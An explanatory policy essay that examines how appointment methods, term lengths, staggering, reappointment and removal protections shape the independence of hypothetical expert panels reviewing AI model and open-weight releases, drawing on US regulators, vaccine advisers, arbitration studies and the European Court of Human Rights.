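# Appointment, Tenure and Removal Protections for Expert Panels That Review AI Releases

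## How developers and politicians can put pressure on a release panel

A release panel is a group of experts who decide, or advise on, whether a developer may release an AI model or its weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access (a closed model) or publish them for anyone to download (open weights). Nobody can recall weights once they are published. The panel's members read test results that show, for example, whether the model can help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. They also question the developer and vote.

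A developer might ask a nine-member panel for permission to publish the weights of its newest model, and find that four members think the tests show a tolerable risk, four disagree, and one is undecided. A lot of money, and possibly a lot of harm, then depends on the undecided member's vote, so it matters who appointed her and who can remove her.

Government officials run federal reviews of AI models in the United States, so the nine-member panel is hypothetical, though the people who would put pressure on it are easy to identify. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough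 to be covered. The framework that followed in August covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight ones. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system modeled on drug approval, which would be closer to a panel with a veto. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* records that the tech industry and other parts of the White House pushed back.

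### Who wants which answer

A developer wants the panel to approve its release, and its reasons need not be cynical. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, argues that open weights let a hospital or a startup build on an advanced model without training its own, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. Companies that supply open-model developers may also want approval. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia and an advocate of open models, met President Trump and the commerce secretary a week before officials showed companies the August framework. The reporting doesn't show that the meeting produced the exemption for open models, and the exemption can be defended on its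 merits. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties and should not pass through the same checkpoint. Still, a panel member reviewing an open model would notice that supporters of its release can get a meeting with the president.

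A developer's competitors may want the panel to block a release. A company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a comparable one is free to download. In July 2026 that seemed a real possibility, because the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come near American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post Anthropic published that month. He acknowledged that stopping US businesses from using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It is hard to infer a firm's position from its business model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed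 out that Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, yet both signed the letter.

Politicians can press a panel to approve a release or to block one. An administration that fears losing a technological race will want fast approvals. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the August framework as an attempt to limit security risks without rules so heavy that Beijing pulls ahead. But the same administration may have a quarrel with one company. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other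 by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither case concerned permission to release a model, but together they show how hard it is to establish motive. Judges with full briefing disagreed about whether the government was protecting military operations or punishing a critic. The ninth member, getting a phone call about a "security concern" with one company's application, would have far less evidence of the caller's motive.

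### Four powers over a member

Outsiders can put pressure on a panel member through four powers: choosing her, renewing her term, dismissing her, and offering or withholding a job when she leaves. Argument alone is fairly harmless, but these powers affect behaviour even before anyone uses them. Recent examples come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a five-seat body that licenses reactors.

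The appointing authority, meaning the person or body with the legal power to fill a seat, can get the decision it wants by choosing people who already favor it, with no need to contact them afterward. This power can influence researchers years before any appointment, since a researcher who hopes for a seat has a reason to tone down a paper that would annoy whoever fills it.

A panel member who wants a second term has to please whoever decides on reappointment. David Wright, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was in this position in 2025. His term ended on June 30, and he would have to step down if the Senate had not confirmed him again by then (Morgan Lewis, *Leadership at the NRC*, 2025). Five days before the deadline, he told senators that the commission was in a "strong position" to speed up licensing, which was what the White House wanted (Axios, 2025). He may have believed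 this, and he might have said the same with ten years left to serve. A large part of the problem with renewable terms is that outside observers cannot tell whether the wish for reappointment influenced what a member said.

**Dismissing.** Trump fired one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and another left in July, which reduced the commission to three members. At a Senate hearing afterwards, two of the three said they thought the president could fire them too, according to Gardner, reporting for Reuters. Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans* reports that one of them, Matthew Marzano, called it a "possibility" that he would lose his seat for turning down an unsafe reactor design, but said he would turn it down anyway. Both men are Democrats describing a Republican president, and what people say they would do under pressure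 is weak evidence in either direction. The chairman, a Republican, gave more concrete evidence at the same hearing. E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions* reports that he confirmed a meeting in which an administration official told the NRC it would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had approved. A remark like that carries more weight after a firing. The threat also doesn't have to work on everyone, because when the nine members are split four to four, swaying the remaining one is enough.

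The prospect of a later job can put pressure on a panel member even if nobody makes her an offer. If she understands frontier models well enough to judge them, she can probably name the companies that would hire her and guess how they would react if she opposed a release. Politicians also control jobs, including more senior public ones. Ho Nieh, whom Trump nominated for Hanson's seat, had worked at the NRC for 20 years and was by then a vice president at the reactor operator Southern Nuclear, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats grill nuclear regulator nominee over safety and legality of Trump agenda*. Nothing about that career is improper, but everyone who still works at the regulator can see that such a path exists.

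The power to reappoint panel members interacts with the power to hire them afterward. If a law forbids reappointment, a member no longer has to worry about whoever might have renewed her term, but she starts thinking sooner about her next employer.

### What independence is, and what it is not

Under at-will removal, the appointing authority can dismiss a panel member for any reason or none. Under for-cause protection, it can dismiss her during her term only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty. For-cause protection is the classic form of formal independence, meaning protection written in the rules. Actual independence is freedom from pressure as observed in members' behaviour, specifically whether they vote against the people who could hurt them.

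A panel member can have actual independence with very little formal protection, as Marzano does if he acts as he said he would. A member whom nobody can dismiss may still lack independence if they vote to improve their chances of a job at the developer. Formal protection can also be weaker than it appears. Democrats called Hanson's dismissal illegal, while Republicans said the White House had the authority. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent on which for-cause protection for such commissions had rested.

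Independence is easily confused with expertise and impartiality. Expertise means knowing how to read the test results. Nieh plainly had expertise in his field, and the senators who questioned him were worried about something else. Impartiality means having no stake in the case and no fixed view of it beforehand. Tenure rules can't guarantee impartiality, because a member with a lifetime seat can still own shares in the developer or have decided years ago that nobody should ever publish weights.

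A panel can lack legal authority over a release however well the law protects its members. The relevant section of Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after the president signed the order, however, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all users. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the review is voluntary "in name only". The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of the president, but its argument seems right at least in that a reviewer without a veto can have great influence when someone else in the same government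 can punish a refusal to cooperate. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Tenure therefore matters for the nine-member panel even if it only advises. Giving the panel a legal veto would add other complications. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and advises including free-speech protections in any licensing scheme either way.

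### Why a few weeks of control can be enough

The Fable 5 episode shows that while a developer still holds the weights, a government can reverse each step it takes, whether or not its controls are wise. The government imposed the controls on June 12, 2026. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went back to a group of more than 100 US companies and agencies in late June, and that Fable 5 returned worldwide around July 1. According to DW, the commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed.

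Open weights allow none of this, and the two sides of the July dispute agree on that point. The letter on Microsoft's site concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control, and Amodei writes that they "cannot be withdrawn". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Governments cannot get every copy back after publication, but they keep some other options. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints.

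Now suppose the ninth member votes no, and the panel refuses the release by five to four. In March the president dismisses her and seats a replacement. In April the developer applies again, the panel approves the release by five to four, and the developer publishes the weights the same afternoon. In September a court rules that the dismissal was unlawful and reinstates her. Her reinstatement does not undo the release that the dismissal was meant to secure, because the weights have been on thousands of hard drives for five months.

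Repetition makes this worse, because a refused developer can apply again, each change in the panel's membership gives it another chance, and a single wrong approval is enough to release a dangerous model. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of getting a dangerous model approved, and the attempts were independent (real ones would not quite be), the probability of at least one success in six attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent.

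The panel can, by contrast, reverse a wrongful refusal next month or next year, but the delay still does harm. Businesses go on paying for closed models, and defenders against cyberattacks may lack tools as good as the attackers have. The signatories also warn that premature restrictions drive innovation overseas. Because competitors are often only months apart, a year's wait could wipe out most of a model's commercial value, which is why a refusal would be an effective way to punish a company. And for the many models that have no dangerous capabilities, irreversible publication does no harm; Amodei himself calls such models a public good. The asymmetry between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals therefore holds for models close to having dangerous capabilities, where a mistaken approval could be very bad. For those models, it is a reason to guard most carefully against a sudden change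 of membership just before a vote.

### The case against insulation

Rules that protect panel members from political pressure also make it harder to remove members who do the job badly. Republicans defended Hanson's removal from the NRC by alleging that he had slow-walked reactor approvals, as E&E News' *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence* reports. If that was true, a strict for-cause rule would have let one unelected official hold up a policy that voters had, at least indirectly, chosen. One critic of the removal, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, feared that safety review would become "a rubber stamp process", according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*. Whether a dismissed official was obstructive or careful depends on whether they were right about the risk, which is usually what is in dispute.

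AI experts also disagree about the risk. The signatories of the open letter expect broad access to strengthen defenders, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, particularly in biology. A panel of nine specialists could be confidently wrong about this for years. Part of the question is also how much risk of catastrophe to accept for how much cheaper software. This is not a technical judgment, and knowing how to run the tests gives nobody a special claim to make it for everyone else.

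Protection from dismissal can also entrench a faction. If a president or an industry fills most of the seats in a single year, its appointees can remain after its influence has faded, and the rule against dismissal protects them just as it would protect impartial members. If sitting members also choose their successors, which is called co-optation, the faction can keep control indefinitely. Its members' knowledge may also become outdated, which happens quickly in AI.

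One option is for a government to review a panel's decisions without interfering with its members. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These checks would work fairly well when a panel wrongly refuses a release, because a court can order it to reconsider. They would come too late when a panel wrongly approves the release of open weights, unless the developer has to wait between the vote and the upload.

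## Who chooses the members

The simplest way to fill a release panel is to let one official choose all its members. This is fast, which helps in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly, and voters know whom to blame for a bad panel. The US health secretary chooses the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should get which vaccines. On June 9, 2025, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). He did not need any other official's approval. Several observers noted that the new members were, like Kennedy, skeptical of vaccines, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*.

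An authority that appoints a whole panel may still choose members who aren't its allies. For decades, health officials rigorously screened candidates for the vaccine committee. But only custom required the screening, so Kennedy could drop it without anyone's approval.

### What "fairly balanced" requires

Kennedy did run into one legal limit, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers groups that advise the president or federal agencies. The act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in both "the points of view represented" and "the functions to be performed", as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote the new committee had cast, according to AAI's *Federal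 Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026). His reasons were that only about six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines and that Kennedy had replaced the whole committee in roughly two days without the normal vetting, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*.

A release panel could take some comfort from this, but it would be a mistake to take much.

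The phrase "points of view" doesn't specify which views count. For example, it is unclear whether a panel on open weights must include someone who thinks no current model is dangerous. Laurence Silberman, one of three appeals judges in Washington who heard a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, thought the wording gave courts no usable standard. Judges can check expertise and vetting more easily than balance of opinion, so a court challenge would be much less likely to succeed against an appointing authority that followed the usual steps and chose well-qualified allies.

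A challenger also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own. According to Georgetown CCF, the medical groups had standing because Kennedy had removed their representatives from the committee's working groups. The ruling came nine months after the dismissals, which would be too late to stop a release of open weights.

The ruling did not produce a working committee either. In October 2026 a government lawyer told the appeals court in Boston that the committee could not meet because officials feared the judge would block any new appointments too (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one appeals judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on.

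The Act may not cover a panel with a veto. Before he ruled, Murphy asked both sides in a *Scheduling Order* (2026) about a footnote in a 2025 Supreme Court decision. In that footnote, the Court stated that a federal task force on preventive medicine had stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. On that reasoning, if Congress gave a release panel binding power, the fair-balance rule would no longer apply to the panel unless Congress wrote a new one.

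### Nomination, confirmation and party balance

The president nominates most senior US regulators, and the Senate must confirm them. The Senate can block a nominee by voting no, or stall by not voting. Sheff (2019) opens with the best-known case, the Senate's refusal to consider anyone President Obama nominated to the Supreme Court seat left by Antonin Scalia. A president can also stall by nominating nobody. The people who get through tend to be acceptable to both sides or to have published little that a senator could object to, and the latter is a poor criterion for choosing scientists. Senate confirmation is a weak check when one party holds both the White House and the Senate.

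The president often chooses the chair as well. *Brief of Former Members of Multimember Boards and Commissions as Amici Curiae* (Reiser, Jernigan and colleagues, 2025), written for 33 former board members, points out that chairs typically control the staff and have more influence over policy than other members. On a release panel, the chair might decide which tests the staff run before anyone votes.

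More than half of federal multimember bodies also have a party-balance rule, which generally limits each party to a bare majority of the seats. Presidents can get around the rule by appointing members of the other party who agree with them. A 1976 report for a Senate committee criticized presidents of both parties for doing this.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, tested whether partisan balance requirements still affect whom presidents appoint. They collected data on 578 appointees to 23 agencies from 1979 to 2014, estimated each person's ideology from campaign donations, and compared appointees from the president's own party with those from the other party. The requirements had a modest effect until the early 1990s and a stronger one from the mid-1990s. Presidents Clinton and Obama, for example, tended to appoint quite conservative Republicans. In a post titled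 *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, Feinstein and Hemel give the example of Richard Glick, whom Trump nominated to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Glick was then general counsel to the Democrats on a Senate committee and had a long record of donating to Democrats.

They favor the explanation that, as the parties sorted themselves by ideology, presidents ran out of qualified people in the other party who shared their views. If Senate pressure had been the cause, the effect should have been largest when the other party controlled the Senate, but they found no apparent relationship.

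This explanation makes party balance look less useful for a release panel. Party balance works where party membership predicts opinion, and opinion on open weights doesn't seem to divide along party lines. Even White House officials have disagreed with one another over licensing. A president who wants open weights published could probably find four well-qualified members of the other party who agree. Feinstein and Hemel also measured only who was appointed, not whether mixed agencies made better decisions.

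A party-balance rule also affects how soon a new president can gain a majority. A president who inherits nine opponents needs five vacancies, but one who inherits a five-to-four panel may need only one. The rule's constitutionality is unsettled. *Partisan Balance Requirements* (Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer, 2015) shows that Justice Department lawyers have consistently called limits on the president's choice of appointees constitutionally suspect, but Take Care's *The Constitutionality of the 5-5-5 Supreme Court Plan* says that no court had ever struck down a party-balance rule.

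### Seats divided among several appointers

Italy's president appoints five of the 15 judges on the Constitutional Court, parliament elects five, and the senior courts elect five. No appointer can block another's choice or fill a majority alone, but each can stall over its own seats. Parliament needs a large majority to elect a judge, and party disagreements left one seat empty for more than a year before parliament filled four at once in February 2025. Dividing seats among appointers tends to produce a mixture of members, each fairly close to whoever chose them.

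A panel member may favor her appointer because of who she is or because she knows who appointed her. The same issue arises in international arbitration, where each side typically appoints one arbitrator and a third is chosen by a neutral method. In *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Puig (2016) distinguishes the selection effect, in which parties pick people who already favor their case, from the affiliation effect, in which arbitrators tend to side with the party that appointed them even while trying to be neutral. Records of real cases mix the two effects together.

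Puig and Strezhnev isolated the affiliation effect with a survey experiment in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), and their companion article, *The David Effect* (2017), describes how they ran it. In the fall of 2015, they sent 28,832 emails to addresses listed by arbitration institutions. Many of the addresses were no longer active, and the survey got 628 responses, fewer than half of them complete. About 16% of those surveyed had served as arbitrators in disputes between investors and states, and most of the rest had arbitrated commercial cases.

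Each participant read about an imaginary dispute between a foreign company and a state over an infrastructure project. The tribunal had already decided who won, and the participant only had to say who should pay the legal costs, a question on which the rules give arbitrators a lot of discretion. The researchers randomly told each participant that the company had appointed her, that the state had, or that both had agreed on her, or told her nothing about how she was appointed.

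Puig reports the result for 266 participants. Those who believed one party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. Random assignment rules out selection, since no party had really picked anyone. That is a large shift for people with no fee at stake and an imaginary client. (The appointer wasn't the only irrelevant influence, either. In the same survey, arbitrators were about 14 points less likely to leave a winner paying its own costs if it came from a poorer country.)

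Hiding the appointer should remove the affiliation effect, because a member can't favor someone she can't identify. The selection effect remains, because a company can still choose an arbitrator who has always sided with companies, and she will do so again without knowing who hired her. Puig's later chapter, *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*, calls blinding promising but discusses its limits and practical problems.

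There are reasons to be cautious about the 20 points. Very few of the people contacted took part, the case was hypothetical, and Puig acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how individual biases add up in a tribunal's joint decision. Kapeliuk (*The Repeat Appointment Factor*, 2010) studied real decisions by elite investment arbitrators whom parties had appointed repeatedly, and found no bias. Her evidence is more realistic than the survey's, but it can't isolate the effect of appointment because companies and states choose which disputes to bring and which to settle.

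A release panel also differs from a tribunal in that its members would judge many applications over several years, and a president might not care about most of them. The effect probably runs in the same direction on a release panel, most clearly where developers fill some of the seats, but nobody has measured its size there. Blinding would be difficult because a president's appointments are public. An official could still collect names from universities, developers and civil-society groups and hide who *nominated* each candidate, though candidates would sometimes guess.

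Developers may ask for a milder power, such as the right to strike a few names from a list, but *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* gives a reason for caution. In consumer-finance disputes, firms know more about the arbitrators than customers do. In the paper's model of these disputes, arbitrators compete to be chosen, and in equilibrium all of them slant toward the industry. A developer that applied to the panel every few months would likewise know the candidates far better than a patients' group or a power company would.

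### Shortlists

Someone other than the appointing authority can draw up the list of candidates. Under US pesticide law, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency appoints a seven-member scientific panel from 12 nominees, six named by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation, and can't appoint anyone else. The nominating agencies can stall appointments by sending no names, or steer the result by sending six people who think alike. The president appoints the directors of both agencies, so their list is less independent of the president than one from a scientific academy would be.

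Missouri gives a professional society, the state bar, a role in choosing judges for the state's highest courts. The bar's members elect three of the seven members of a commission that sends the governor three names for each vacancy. If the governor hasn't chosen one after 60 days, the commission does. A release panel could easily adopt the same deadline.

Shortlists from learned bodies tend to favor established people with good reputations among their peers. In AI this has drawbacks as well as benefits, because many senior academics have never trained a frontier model, and many of the people who have trained one work for developers. Voters also can't remove an academy's committee.

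### Co-optation and its closed circle

Co-optation, in which sitting members choose new ones, keeps politicians furthest from the selection. India's Supreme Court comes close to this model. The chief justice and the four most senior judges recommend new judges, and the government may send a name back once but must appoint the person if the judges insist. Governments have still delayed appointments by leaving recommendations unanswered for months. Meta's Oversight Board also gives sitting members a role in selection, through a membership committee.

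The objection to letting members choose new members is that they choose people like themselves. Suppose five of nine panel members believe that nobody should ever publish the weights of a capable model. They outvote the other four on every vacancy, including those the four leave, and eventually the panel is unanimous without any pressure from developers or politicians. Such a system can be hard to change from outside. In 2015, India's Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given the government and other outsiders a share in choosing judges.

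Defenders of co-optation have three replies, and they aren't equally good. Outside nominations bring in names the members might not have thought of, but the majority can ignore them unless the rules reserve some seats for outside nominees. Term limits remove individuals, but the faction picks their successors. A confirming body is a stronger safeguard because it can reject a fifth or sixth member of the same school, but it gives politicians a role in appointments again and a way to stall them. Requiring seven of nine votes for each new member would also protect the minority, but it could cause deadlock.

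### Lotteries

When members are drawn by lot from a pool of qualified candidates, the candidates have nobody to please at the final stage. The contest shifts to who gets into the pool, and the draw can't correct a biased pool. At Mexico's National Electoral Institute, which runs the country's elections, an expert committee lists five candidates for each open seat, and the lower house of congress is supposed to choose by a two-thirds vote. In March 2023 the parties couldn't agree, so officials drew four members, including the institute's new president, by lot. Opposition critics complained that the lists contained people close to the governing party.

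If half of a large pool would approve a particular release, a panel of nine drawn at random from it has a 50 per cent chance of an approving majority. If a developer gets enough sympathetic people into the pool to raise that share to 60 per cent, the chance rises to about 73 per cent. Even a fair pool can produce uneven panels. When opinion in the pool is evenly split, seven or more of the nine members will lean the same way about 18 per cent of the time. Separate draws for, say, security specialists and biologists would guarantee a spread of expertise, though not of opinion.

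### Nine seats under two designs

In the first design, the president nominates all nine members of the new panel, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than five seats. Feinstein and Hemel's findings suggest he would get about five reliable allies on questions that divide the parties, though he might get nine on open weights. A developer can't appoint members, but it has only one office to lobby, and if it persuades the president, it can influence as many seats as he can.

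The second design divides the nine seats among several selectors. The president fills three from an academy's shortlists, the two party leaders in the Senate fill one each, a professional society of computer scientists fills two, and a lottery fills two. Under this design the president can influence at most four seats, his own three and the one his party's Senate leader fills. That is one short of a majority, and the academy limits his choice for three of them.

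The developer may be in a better position than before. If it employs or funds many of the people who run the academy and the society, it can influence five seats without approaching the White House. It might gain more seats through the lottery. If 40 per cent of the pool favors its application, the chance that at least one of the two drawn members does is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. Having a body with little industry money draw up the president's three shortlists would cut the developer's reach from five seats to two, plus any it gains through the lottery.

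The divided panel would be slower to fill, and no single person would answer for its membership. In the United States it could probably only advise. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not appoint voting members of the Federal Election Commission, because those members exercised significant authority under federal law. The same rule would apply to a release panel with a legal veto, so someone else would have to make the two Senate leaders' appointments.

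## Term length, staggering and reappointment

Both of these designs describe the panel's initial membership. After that, a president's influence depends on how often seats open, and so on how long terms last and when they end. If all nine terms end together, the president at the time can replace the entire panel. If terms are staggered, meaning they end on different dates, a president can fill only a few seats at a time.

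### How long a new president waits for a majority

On a panel with n seats and T-year terms that end at even intervals, one seat opens every T/n years. A new president with no allies on the panel needs to fill m seats for a majority, where m = floor(n/2) + 1. ("Floor" means rounding down, so m is 4 on a seven-member panel and 5 on a nine-member panel.) The first seat may open on the president's first day or as late as T/n years afterward, and the remaining m − 1 seats follow at intervals of T/n years. The president therefore waits between (m − 1)T/n and mT/n years for a majority.

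The Federal Reserve Board, which helps set US interest rates, has seven governors with 14-year terms, and a seat opens every two years. The Federal Reserve says this arrangement is meant to provide insulation from "day-to-day political pressures." Terms end on January 31 of even-numbered years, and presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years, so a president with no allies on the Board would wait about seven years to fill a fourth seat and gain a majority. Based on the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026), a president who took office in January 2029 could fill Christopher Waller's seat in 2030, Michael Barr's in 2032, Michelle Bowman's in 2034 and Philip Jefferson's in 2036. The president would have to win reelection to gain that majority, and would then have it for about a year.

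The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has five seats with evenly staggered seven-year terms. A seat opens every 1.4 years, so a hostile president would need 2.8 to 4.2 years to fill a majority of three. A nine-seat release panel with evenly staggered three-year terms, the length that members of Meta's Oversight Board serve, would have a vacancy every four months. A hostile president could fill a majority of five in about 1.3 to 1.7 years.

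If a panel has nine seats with evenly staggered terms of T years, a seat opens every T/9 years. When the first opens on inauguration day, the fifth opens 4T/9 years later. Terms must therefore be longer than nine years to prevent a president from filling a majority of seats through expiring terms in four years, and longer than 18 years to prevent it in eight.

These waits apply only if the president can't dismiss members before their terms end. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court blocked Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, and on the same day held the FTC's for-cause protection unconstitutional (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) summarises both rulings). The president can therefore dismiss FTC commissioners at will, without the 2.8-year wait.

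Staggering usually begins by giving the founding members terms of different lengths. On a nine-seat panel with nine-year terms, one member would serve one year, another two, and so on up to nine. The president who sets up the panel picks all of them and fills the seats that open while he is still in office, so his successor inherits nine of his appointees and waits four to five years for a majority. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, suggest that one reason presidents sometimes agree to create independent commissions, which they generally dislike, is that a president who expects to lose power can fill a new one with sympathizers and protect his policies for years. Congress could leave four of the nine seats empty until after the next presidential election, but the next president would then need only one more seat for a majority, which may be too few if the aim was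 to slow him down.

### Members who leave early

Many members don't serve to the last day of their terms, and this changes the numbers a good deal. Let h be the yearly rate at which members leave for reasons other than the end of their terms, so that h = 0.1 means roughly one in ten leaves each year. A seat keeps its occupant for L years only if her term runs past that point and she doesn't quit first. With even staggering, the terms of a fraction 1 − L/T of the members run past it. Each of those members has a probability of e^(−hL) of staying. Multiplying the two gives the share of seats that never change hands, so the expected share that a president can refill within L years (for L up to T) is

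1 − e^(−hL)(1 − L/T)

For the Fed over one presidential term, with h = 0.1 and L = 4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67 and 1 − 4/14 is about 0.71. Their product, 0.48, is the share of the board expected to remain. The president can therefore expect to fill about 52 per cent of the board, or 3.6 of its seven seats, compared with two if every member served a full term.

The guess of 0.1 seems fair, since governors do leave early. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* puts their median time in office at a little over five years and notes that only two have served more than 14 years in the past half-century. The Congressional Research Service lists 46 new governors from the start of Jimmy Carter's presidency to May 2026, or about 3.7 every four years. The match with 3.6 is partly luck, since the list counts a seat twice if two people fill it in succession and the formula counts it once.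 Still, 3.7 is far more than two. Carter appointed six governors in a single term, and five of them were on the board when he left office, although on paper it should have taken him at least six years to appoint a majority.

This is partly because few governors start with a full 14-year term. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that the terms run on fixed dates, so most new governors take over the rest of a predecessor's term. Many are also tenured academics, whose universities will hold their posts for only two or three years.

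A release panel would draw on some of the same people, plus engineers whom developers would be keen to hire away. With nine seats, nine-year terms and h = 0.1, a president could expect to refill 5.6 seats in four years, so nine-year terms, which looked just long enough, are too short. Twelve-year terms bring the figure down to 5.0. If h is 0.2, even lifetime seats wouldn't rule out a takeover, because a president could expect to refill 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 per cent, of the seats, which is about five of nine. Past a certain point, adding years to the term does very little, and it would be better to spend money on salaries or persuade universities to hold a professor's job open for longer. Nobody knows what h would be for such a panel, but something near 0.2 seems quite possible.

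The formula treats every member as equally likely to leave, but members consider who would replace them. Devins and Lewis studied 12 US regulatory commissions, including the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. After the White House changed parties, commissioners from the new president's party left about 11 months before their terms ended, on average. Commissioners from the other party left only about four and a half months early, probably because leaving would give the president a seat to fill. Outgoing presidents also tend to give members of their own party the terms that expire last. The first seats to open for a new president are therefore often ones his party already held, so filling them doesn't increase its share of the commission.

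Devins and Lewis concluded that turnover did not give presidents the quick control they had expected. A president took nine or ten months on average to get a majority from his own party, but that includes presidents who succeeded someone from the same party and needed only a month or two. After a change of party, it took 13 to 14 months. Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20, partly because the Senate had become slower to confirm people. Presidents took 26 months on average to *appoint* a majority themselves. This is consistent with the staggering formula, which gives two to three years for a commission with five seats and five-year terms, a common arrangement.

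The 26-month figure is more useful for a release panel, because opinion on open weights doesn't seem to follow party lines and a president would want people he had chosen himself. The commissions in the data also operated while presidents mostly respected for-cause protection. Devins has since become much more pessimistic about such rules, and argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (2026) that ordinary political bargaining matters more than agencies' statutory design or the Supreme Court's removal doctrine.

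Some members instead stay too long, as holdovers who keep serving after their terms expire until a successor takes the seat. The Fed allows this. Stephen Miran's term as governor ended on January 31, 2026, and he stayed until Kevin Warsh replaced him on May 22. Holdover service keeps a panel working while politicians argue about nominees, but a holdover no longer has a fixed term to protect her. The president can delay nominating a successor if he likes her votes, or send a name to the Senate immediately if he dislikes them. Limiting holdover service to a few months would reduce this pressure but leave some seats empty.

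### One term or several

On a panel with three-year renewable terms, every member comes up for renewal at least once during a four-year presidency. Reappointment records alone, like arbitration records, can't show whether this changes anyone's votes, because a reappointed member may have voted to please the president or may have already agreed with the president.

The best evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments. The court has one judge from each member state, and that judge sits on cases against the state that nominated her. Until 2010, judges served six-year renewable terms. A judge who wanted another term needed her government to put her on its list of candidates again, even if she had recently ruled against it.

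Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) used a new dataset of dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, which show how individual judges voted. It found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. The stronger pattern was disagreement among judges about how far the court should defer to states. Tenure rules for a review panel will not change this kind of disagreement, such as members' existing beliefs about open weights.

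In June 2010, a change to the court's founding treaty replaced renewable terms with a single nine-year term. It applied immediately to sitting judges, who could no longer be reappointed. Judges' tendency to favor the states that had nominated them then fell significantly. Selection can't easily explain the drop, because nobody had chosen these judges with the new rule in mind.

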